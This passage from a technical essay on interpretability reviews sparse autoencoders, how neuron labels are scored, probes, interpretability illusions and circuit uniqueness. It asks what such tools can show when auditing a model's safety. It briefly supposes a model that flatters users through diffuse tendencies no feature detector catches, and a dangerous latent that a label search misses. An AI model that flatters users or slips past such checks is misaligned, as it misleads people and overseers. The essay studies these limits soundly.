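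Some concepts may not divide into features that can be counted. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. The days of the week form a loop, and colours, temperatures and years lie on other curved shapes. These shapes affect the model's behaviour, since moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed its predictions smoothly. The sparse autoencoders covered each shape with many overlapping latents, each active on part of it. Among the latents for years, some tracked the final digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

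A loop can be cut into pieces in many ways, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds can lead to different, equally valid cuts. The number of features in "day of the week" depends on what counts as a feature. If a feature can be a loop, there is one. If a feature has to be a direction, a flat loop takes up two, and if each day counts separately, there are seven. "Every feature" therefore covers a different collection under each count, even though the loop is the same.

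### Many directions, but perhaps not only directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions. Its weak form covers many features, and its strong form covers all or nearly all of them. A list of directions can be a complete list of features only if the strong form is true.

An argument from 2024, which Engels and colleagues cite, accepts the weak form and doubts the strong one. It goes roughly like this:

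1. Experiments have found many features that are directions.
2. That leaves open whether the remaining features are directions too.
3. Anyone who vouches for a whole model because every direction on a list looks safe is assuming that everything the model computes with is on the list, and that people can understand each entry by itself.
4. A network could compute in ways that make either assumption false.
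5. The success of the search for directions is therefore not enough to justify vouching for the whole model.

A loop counter shows how people could fail to understand an entry on the list. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps count of the repetitions. The count appears in neither the user's input nor the program's output, so someone who studied it by comparing it with the input might never work out its purpose. A network could have a direction that does similar bookkeeping. It would be on the list, but people might not be able to tell from the texts that activate it whether it was safe.

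Tacit knowledge could be missing from the list. An adding machine gives the same answer for 3 + 5 as for 5 + 3, but no part of it stores the rule that order doesn't matter. The rule follows from how the parts work together. Similarly, a language model might flatter its users because hundreds of slight tendencies in different layers add up. The claim "No feature of this model represents flattery" could then be true even though the model flatters people.

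The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the second is especially strong here because a sparse autoencoder can only return directions, whatever the activations contain. The fourth premise is about what networks could do, and neither example is a finding about a real model. The curved shapes in Llama come closer, but a defender of the strong form can reply that a flat loop is just two directions used together.

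Some evidence also supports the defender. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of an activation predicts its squared length almost perfectly, as one would expect if the activation were a sum of many features at nearly right angles. The part of the error that they couldn't predict did markedly worse on the same test. Overall, the evidence neither proves nor refutes the strong form. This is enough for the argument, because a person who uses the list to vouch for the model needs grounds for thinking the list is complete.

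### What a definite claim has to state

A dictionary can be useful without being complete. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating one as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. For example, a researcher who wants to find a feature for errors in code needs only one good latent. Incomplete dictionaries can also be improved. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates and kept those that recurred most often. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as the originals.

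This is a good reply on behalf of the tool, and it works well for "some" claims. It doesn't rescue a claim about every feature. A claim about every latent of one dictionary is still worth making, though, provided that it says which dictionary it means. That takes five pieces of information:

- **The model**, including the version, since further training can change the activations.
- **The layer**, and whether the dictionary describes the residual stream there or the output of an MLP. In GPT-2, the share of stable latents rises with depth.
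- **The tool and its settings.** Gerasimov and colleagues compared two types of autoencoder that used about the same number of active latents per token. One had 0.3% unstable latents and explained 83% of the variance, while the other had 9.8% and explained 89%.
- **The dictionary size**, because a larger dictionary adds some latents and divides or combines others.
- **The seed**, because a second run can produce a substantially different list.

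The random seed is the easiest of these to overlook. One study found that many latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 matched, which seemed to show that features persist from layer to layer. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this result depended on the seed, because they learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same one.

Publishing the trained dictionary settles all five points. Anyone with the file, the model and the inputs can then check a claim such as "Each of the 16,384 latents in this file scored below the danger threshold on these inputs."

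## What makes a name or label adequate

Publishing a dictionary specifies which latents a claim is about, but it doesn't show that, say, latent 4,012 corresponds to anything in the model or that its label is right. Researchers identify components by index, direction or label, and each method can fail differently.

An index, such as "latent 4,012 in this file", is exact, but it doesn't describe what the latent does or identify the same latent in a dictionary trained with another seed. A direction is a list of numbers that anyone can compare with other directions or add to an activation. Each latent has two directions, a column in the decoder and a row in the encoder, and the encoder row determines when the latent is active. A label, such as "Arabic text", is what people read and search for, but unlike an index or a direction, it can be false.

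A name that is adequate for testing claims about features should pass four tests:

1. It picks out something that the model really uses.
2. It picks out one thing, rather than several things or a fragment of one.
3. It still picks out that thing on inputs that nobody has tried yet.
4. If it comes with a label, the label fits.

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. A latent can have an accurate label but play no part in the model's answers, or have a wrong label but affect those answers a great deal.

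### A label is a claim about every input

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, spell out what it takes for a label to be true. If the label describes inputs of kind C, and a(q) is the component's activation on input q, then for every input q:

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is of kind C.

Like the earlier claim about latent 4,012 and Arabic, this combines two "every" claims. The component must be active on every input of kind C (the "all" half), and every input it is active on must be of kind C (the "only" half).

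Few labels would pass a test that strict, so researchers measure how close each half is to true. Recall is the share of C inputs on which the latent is active, and precision is the share of the latent's active inputs that are of kind C. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Some papers, including Huang's, treat the label as a prediction of the latent's activity and so swap the two terms, which doesn't change F1.

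Suppose researchers test the label "Arabic" on 10,000 passages, of which 100 contain Arabic.

| Activation of the latent | Passages | Passages with Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 20 | 20 |
| From 4 to 8 | 60 | 45 |
| Above 0 but below 4 | 120 | 15 |
| 0 | 9,800 | 20 |

The latent is active on 200 passages, but only 80 of them contain Arabic, so precision is 40%. Recall is 80% and F1 is 0.53. The 20 strongest activations are all on passages that contain Arabic, so anyone who checked only those would miss the errors. Most errors come from the weak activations, where only one passage in eight contains Arabic.

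We could make the "only" half true by counting the latent as active only above 8. Precision would then be 100%, but recall would fall to 20%. A threshold of 4 gives 81% precision and 65% recall. Weak activations matter less individually, since a latent's contribution to the reconstruction is proportional to its activation. But a researcher whose label covers only strong activations has to state the threshold with it and accept the resulting recall.

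### How researchers score labels

Large networks have too many components for people to label by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that a high-scoring label could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the label describes only a correlation between the text and the neuron's activations.

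Huang and colleagues found that high scores were unreliable even on ordinary text. GPT-4's score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does. The label would almost always get a perfect score, although half of it is wrong.

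To test both halves properly, the researchers took 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For the "all" half, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. For the "only" half, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fitted the label. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted, 50% of the text that activated them fitted the label, and F1 was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, the original score was almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1).

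Some of the difficulty comes from vague wording in the labels rather than from the neurons themselves. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include all Italian food. No test can settle a claim like that until someone decides what it covers. A more recent labelling method, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), uses a judge model instructed to give low marks to vague umbrella labels and to lists of unrelated things.

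Judging a label also requires choosing a score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on pets. The overlap in the table is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
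|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Checking a label requires both recall and precision, because a label that is too narrow can score as well as the correct one on recall, and one that is too broad can score as well on precision.

Two checks can test any method of scoring labels. One randomly removes half of the inputs that count as fitting the label, and the other adds random inputs until twice as many count as fitting. Both changes make a good label worse, so the score should fall. Of 18 methods, only five reliably passed both checks: F1, overlap, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve.

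The sampling mattered as much as the formula. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, adding the random inputs lowered the correlation for 99.9% of neurons. When they took half of the inputs from the strongest activations, as Bills and colleagues did, the correlation fell for only 60%.

Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label and the neuron agree, failed both checks. The Arabic example shows why. The label and the latent agree on 9,860 of the 10,000 passages, so accuracy is 98.6% even though precision is 40%. A latent that was never active would score higher, at 99%, because only 1% of the passages contain Arabic.

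Another approach is to create new inputs from the label. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for neurons in image networks:

1. They keep neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to typical ones, and take each neuron's top 20 images.
2. They crop these images to the part that activates the neuron, group similar crops and match each group to phrases from a fixed list.
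3. They have an image generator draw each phrase, and measure how often the drawings push the neuron into the top 1% of its usual range.

The phrases "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both came from images that strongly activated the same neuron. Drawings of "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time, compared with 26% for drawings of "small round beards". For the network ResNet-50, the average rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method.

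That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the method discards labels with below-average rates and then recalculates the average. Without this verification step, the rate was 73%, still a clear improvement. A more serious limitation is that the rate measures only the "all" half of a label. "Dog" would get a perfect rate for the pets neuron, since every drawing of a dog would activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues had already pointed out that tests on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow. The inputs also have to be realistic. The rate fell to 75% for a network trained on satellite photographs, which the generated images did not closely resemble.

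Some recent tests cover both halves and look beyond the strongest activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model writes labels from examples of both weak and strong activations, and another uses the labels to predict when a latent will be active. The test includes texts on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. These texts are the most likely to expose a label that fits a whole family of latents rather than one. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count tests of this kind as the stronger evidence for a label, and rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the latent.

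### When a latent is not one feature

A label can also fail because the latent itself matches a feature poorly. In feature splitting, several latents divide a feature between them. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L" in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B. This split does little harm, because both latents are easy to describe and a researcher can use them together.

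A division that follows no pattern is worse. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this incoherent splitting and gives the example of two latents that are active on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. Each looks like a "mathematics" latent when examined alone, so testing latents one at a time doesn't reveal the problem.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because anyone can check them. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, and then looked for the latent that best matched the probe. Latent 6,510 in one dictionary seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on the token "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1,085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

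The experiment then showed that latent 1,085 had taken over the job:

1. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6,510's. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "S" direction.
2. Ablating it reduced the model's tendency to name the right letter far more than ablating any other latent did.
3. When the researchers first removed the "S" direction from it, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

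This happens because training rewards having few active latents. "Short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with separate latents for the word and its first letter would need two active latents for it. A dictionary can get the same reconstruction with one by adding the "S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the "S" latent inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues proved that this lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only together with another. They also reproduced it with four artificial features. The decoder direction of the general latent matched its feature perfectly, but its encoder had learned to keep the latent inactive when the more specific feature was present. So the latent's direction, but not its activity, was a good name for the feature.

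Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of dictionaries tested for it, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The researchers think their measure undercounts it, since it includes only cases in which a single latent clearly takes over. The exceptions are hard to predict, because the "S" latent's strongest examples don't suggest that it will fail to activate on "short". Lamsiyah's survey gives this as a reason not to treat an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent. Switching off the "S" latent, number 6,510, to make the model forget which words start with S would leave "short" unaffected.

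The same label can also apply to several latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents that people had labelled in two small models. About 82% shared their label with at least one other latent, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents across 18 layers. Some of these may carry the same information at different points in the model, while others may do different jobs that a two-word label doesn't distinguish. We can't tell which from the label alone, so "the plural-nouns latent is harmless" is ambiguous until someone adds an index to identify the latent.

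A dead latent is never active, so it has the opposite defect of naming nothing. Most latents in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. The "only" half of any label is trivially true of a dead latent, because no input can activate it and serve as a counterexample. Dead latents also pass any test for harmful activity, which can inflate the share of latents counted as harmless. Researchers often remove them first. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which tests labels for latents of image models, filters out latents that are dead, almost dead or active too often, then samples from the rest. This is sensible, but the resulting scores describe only the remaining latents, and an almost dead latent could be one for a rare and dangerous feature.

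### Accurate labels in an untrained network

A latent that passes all the tests for labels may still have little to do with anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. Some of these versions were taken from before training began, and others were made by replacing the trained weights with noise. A Llama model wrote labels for 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

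For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token got fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

Most of these latents were easy to explain. One in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and its label was roughly that. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for the word and a language model can describe it. The label is then accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. Some labels were inaccurate. A latent in another random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the Llama model wrote that it responded to people or things with authority over something.

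Heap and colleagues don't conclude that the latents of trained models are meaningless. In the random networks, latents tended to be active on one token or a handful. In the later layers of trained networks, they were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader latents still had labels that worked well. The average score doesn't show this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the network for comparison.

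Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether GPT-2 XL used the information that GPT-4's labels attributed to its neurons. On prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about 2000. If the neuron carried the year, the model should have answered 2001. They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer in this way. Patching a group of neurons with suitable labels had about as much effect as patching random neurons, except when the labels were about numbers. Groups chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. Those layers therefore stored the information, but GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to which neurons carried it.

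An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from 2024 that works as follows in a simplified network. Neuron 1 is 1 for questions about Paris and −1 for questions about Rome, but nothing later in the network reads it. Neuron 2 is always 0, but the output would respond if it changed. Now take the direction halfway between the two neurons and copy the activation's position along it from a Paris run into a Rome run:

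(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Neuron 2 is now 1, and the answer shifts towards Paris. This change travels through a neuron that the model never used for this purpose. The direction still looks like the model's "Paris" feature because it separates the two cities and changes the answer when patched.

Failed interventions are inconclusive too. If two components carry the same information, ablating either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both.

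### Two labels for one latent

Suppose a latent responds to organophosphates, a family of chemicals that includes many pesticides and some nerve agents. In a test set, it is active on all 80 passages about pesticides, all 20 about nerve agents, and nothing else.

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organophosphates | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Pesticides | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Nerve agents | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |

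The claim "the latent is active only on text about pesticides" is false, but it becomes true if we replace "pesticides" with "organophosphates", even though the latent hasn't changed. The label determines which "every" claim we test, so it can determine the result. Relabelling can also make a confusing neuron look simple, as when Cammarata replaced "cat faces and car fronts" with "V-shapes".

A safety check that searches the labels for weapons would flag this latent only if it were labeled "nerve agents". Choosing the label with the better score makes the problem worse, because "pesticides" scores much higher than "nerve agents". This will tend to happen whenever the dangerous texts that activate a latent are rarer than the harmless ones. The search might miss even the fully accurate label.

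Kim and colleagues note that different language models often write contradictory labels for the same latent, and that scoring methods can rate the same label differently. Their system compares labels from three models under three scoring methods and helps people decide which of 16,384 latents to inspect. Agreement between the models is some evidence that a label is right, though the models may share biases.

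It is safer to find a latent by its label and test it by its index or direction, because the label doesn't affect what the model writes when a researcher amplifies the latent.

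## When one example proves that something exists

Once a researcher has picked out a component by its index or direction, a single test of it seems enough to settle a "some" claim. The argument is short:

1. This name picks out a component of the network.
2. That component has the property F.
3. So some component has the property F.

The argument is valid whether "some" is read substitutionally or objectually, and it requires no knowledge of the rest of the network. The first premise fails if the name refers to nothing, as with the latent at 225 degrees that matched no feature. The second fails if the test for F can give false positives.

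Researchers usually have to search for a witness, though, often by training a second model to find it. A search through enough candidates may succeed on any network, so the existence claim can be true without being informative about the particular network being studied. A witness is informative only if the search is more likely to succeed on a network that has the structure in question than on one that lacks it. If a search succeeds on 95 out of 100 networks with random weights, its success on a trained network is little evidence of anything that training produced.

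### Searches that nearly always succeed

Probes, the small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, show the problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to assign each word to one of 45 part-of-speech categories, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was right 97.3% of the time. This probe looks like an example that proves some function of the activations gives a word's part of speech.

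They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these categories, but the probe still scored 92.8%. It could do so by recognising each word and memorising its category, which would work with any network whose activations identify the word.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and for this probe it was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real categories and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26 points, so it was much better evidence despite being slightly less accurate. On another task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a hidden layer did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

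A probe's score on random categories depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the model's representations contribute nothing to the random task. The objection is fair because a probe can look up a word's random category only if the activations identify the word.

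*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control for this shortcut shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. A probe that relied only on position would not be expected to beat this control. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat it, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

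Interventions should be less likely to mislead than probes, because they test what a network does with its activations. In a framework called causal abstraction, researchers write down an algorithm for a task, change one of the algorithm's intermediate values and make the matching change inside the network. If the two always give the same output after these changes, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The intermediate value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, which translates the activations into new coordinates and back. The claim that the network implements the algorithm then means that at least one alignment map makes the two match.

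Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, this claim is true of any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each output that might be needed.
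- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself, because the second assumption lets it identify the exact input and the third lets it substitute an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires.

In practice, the last assumption was unnecessary. The researchers used a standard task with sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Their algorithm finds the repeated name and answers with the other one. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of interventions, although they can't do the task.

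### A direction that works through a dormant route

Restricting the search to single directions doesn't remove the problem. The Paris and Rome example in the previous section showed that patching along a direction can change an answer through a neuron the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 small. They explain it with a toy network that has three hidden neurons and simply returns its input x:

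hidden activations = (x, 0, x)

output = (0 × neuron 1) + (2 × neuron 2) + (1 × neuron 3) = x

Neuron 3 carries the signal from x to the output. Neuron 1 also follows x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes (2 × 2) + 1 = 5. Patching neuron 3 would give the same output, so someone who looked only at outputs would count both directions as witnesses.

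The experiment on GPT-2 used the same task with two names. Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads that use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They ran it once in that MLP and once in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

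| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that later components can't read. MLPs have plenty of room for one, because at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of this MLP's activations have no effect on its output. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without this part, whereas the residual-stream direction lost little. (Every direction in the residual stream affects something later, so there the researchers removed the part that the three main name-reading heads ignore.)

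Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely because similar directions should exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained signals that cancelled so neatly.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the geometry of the network. They also point out that the MLP direction switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failed search. The residual-stream direction switched it in 74.8%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer, so one can matter without switching the answer by itself. That is reasonable, but it supports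 only the weaker claim that the direction influences the answer, not that it controls it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail. In the toy network, even neuron 3 has a disconnected part, because raising neuron 3 by 2 and lowering neuron 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this happens only because the new direction is less than half as long as the original. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to full length. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the result worse, but it makes the output exactly 5, so neuron 3 passes.

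The illusory direction also passes the test. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves only that direction. So we can't tell from the toy network whether the test is reliable.

Makelov and colleagues themselves raise a better objection. If we rotate the toy network's hidden layer and adjust the weights to match, the illusory direction becomes a neuron that carries the signal, but the network still computes the same function. So whether the direction is genuine depends on which parts we count as components. They answer that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and that a transformer's components do recognisably different jobs.

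A false witness is easier to recognise when it connects two unrelated concepts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine subjects but has no outgoing connections. They take the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can change the verb from "is" to "are". The model then appears to use plural verbs after feminine subjects, although the subject's gender has no effect on the verb when nothing is patched.

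The same paper reports such false witnesses in real language models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The alignment maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. Such a direction may be a fact about geometry, but that doesn't make the claim about verbs true.

### How to check a witness

Restricting the candidates in advance makes a search more likely to fail. When Hewitt and Liang reduced their probe's hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10, its accuracy on real parts of speech barely changed (97.2%), but its accuracy on random ones fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Restricting the alignment map also changes whether an untrained Pythia model with 410 million parameters counts as implementing the names algorithm. It does with a flexible map but not with a linear one. With the linear map, the match improves during training roughly as the model learns the task.

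A restriction needs a justification, however, because a linear search will miss a value that the network stores in a way no linear map can read. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose a map that is neither too weak nor too powerful. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may have learned part of the task.

Running the same search on a random network shows how much of a result depends on what the network learned. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the layer 8 MLP with random ones of similar scale, trained a new direction there, and added the effect of patching it to the real MLP's output. The new direction reduced the preference for the right name even more than the original had. As with the accurate labels for latents in random networks, the original finding can still be true, but it is poor evidence that this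 MLP learned to track the names.

Testing on new inputs can show that a witness only memorised its examples. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored poorly on sentences with another set. The earlier perfect matches therefore don't show that the map has a general way to read the repeated name from the activations. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction could succeed by learning to return one particular answer.

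But this check would not have caught the illusory direction in the names task, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested that direction on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

Interventions can show whether the network uses what a probe finds. In the example about verbs, a probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from the added neuron, so "some neuron records gender" is true. Setting that neuron to any value changes nothing, so "the model uses this neuron to choose the verb" is false. Patching the halfway direction alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. Patching its two parts separately helps, because the gender part has no effect on the verb, and the verb part hardly changes between "man" and "woman", which are both singular.

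### "A circuit" and "the circuit"

A witness that survives every check still proves only that some circuit performs a task. Researchers often go further and call it the circuit for that task, which adds an "every" claim. If F(x) means "circuit x performs the task", the two claims about a circuit c are:

"c is a circuit that performs the task": F(c)

"c is the circuit that performs the task": F(c) ∧ ∀x (F(x) → x = c)

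The second formula means that c performs the task and that every circuit that performs it is identical to c. A single other circuit that performs the task refutes the formula.

A network can have many rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough for them to test every circuit. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right when run alone. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such interpretations across the 85 circuits, an average of 536 per circuit.

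Starting from the algorithm gave no unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues chose two of the many logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps under intervention. Both formulas matched the network perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings to it.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

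Some of these explanations may differ by only a connection or two, so the totals probably exaggerate how much they differ. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits with as little overlap as possible, again using the task with two names. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, out of roughly 32,500. Each selected the right name every time with all other edges set to zero, yet they shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes.

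Removing either circuit reduced the rest of the network's accuracy to about 46%. A circuit can therefore be sufficient, and damaging to remove, without being the only one. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. The removal result makes that less certain, because the network without the first circuit still had 1,193 of the second circuit's edges but failed. Either the 96 shared edges are important, or the second circuit works well only when most of the network is switched off. The search also chooses among about 2^32,500 subsets of edges, so it would be useful to know how often it succeeds on a GPT-2 with random weights.

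Other experiments have found alternative circuits in different models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a reported group of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting the neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with ones from other inputs, so even the claim that a circuit performs the task may depend on the kind of ablation.

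A circuit for a whole task may also combine several mechanisms that handle different examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that circuits from different versions of the same task can share few edges and do poorly on each other's examples. Two circuits that share few edges could be alternatives that handle the same examples or specialists that handle different ones. Testing each circuit on the other's examples can distinguish these cases, because only alternatives should do well.

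The phrase "the circuit for this task" can also suggest that the circuit serves no other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests this in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When circuits were made of whole components, those for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs, although removing the components that recurred across a task's examples did more damage than removing a random set of the same size. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but varied more from one example to the next.

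Uniqueness isn't always necessary. Méloux and colleagues note that any explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control a network, and that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to disable a dangerous ability, because other circuits might still produce it. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three edges for the names task, and when they removed any one of those edges, the search still found other good circuits.

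### When a search finds nothing

A "some" claim can still be true when one proposed example fails. The illusory direction in GPT-2's MLP isn't evidence that the model fails to represent the position of the repeated name, and Makelov and colleagues found a much better direction for that position in the residual stream.

A search can also fail because its method is too weak. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of items and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. One candidate algorithm began by copying the first item. Every alignment map they tried scored about 50% for this algorithm. But further tests suggested that the network did encode the first item and that the flexible map was too small to use it.

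Sometimes the search covers the wrong things. Wu and colleagues looked for the position of the repeated name in each attention head of GPT-2's layer 8, and every head scored 0%, but the heads' combined output scored about 48%. The search covered all 12 heads in the layer, so it is evidence against any single head carrying the information alone. It doesn't rule out that some group of heads does, and there are 4,083 possible groups of two or more.

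## What a sample or a full sweep can show

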